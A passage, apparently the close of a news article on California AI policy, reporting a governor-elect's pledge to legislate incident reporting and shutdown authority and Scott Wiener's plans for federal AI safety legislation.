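The next moves are therefore likely to come from Sacramento. Governor-elect Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener said in February that audits might return under the next governor. He will be in Congress by then, and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.
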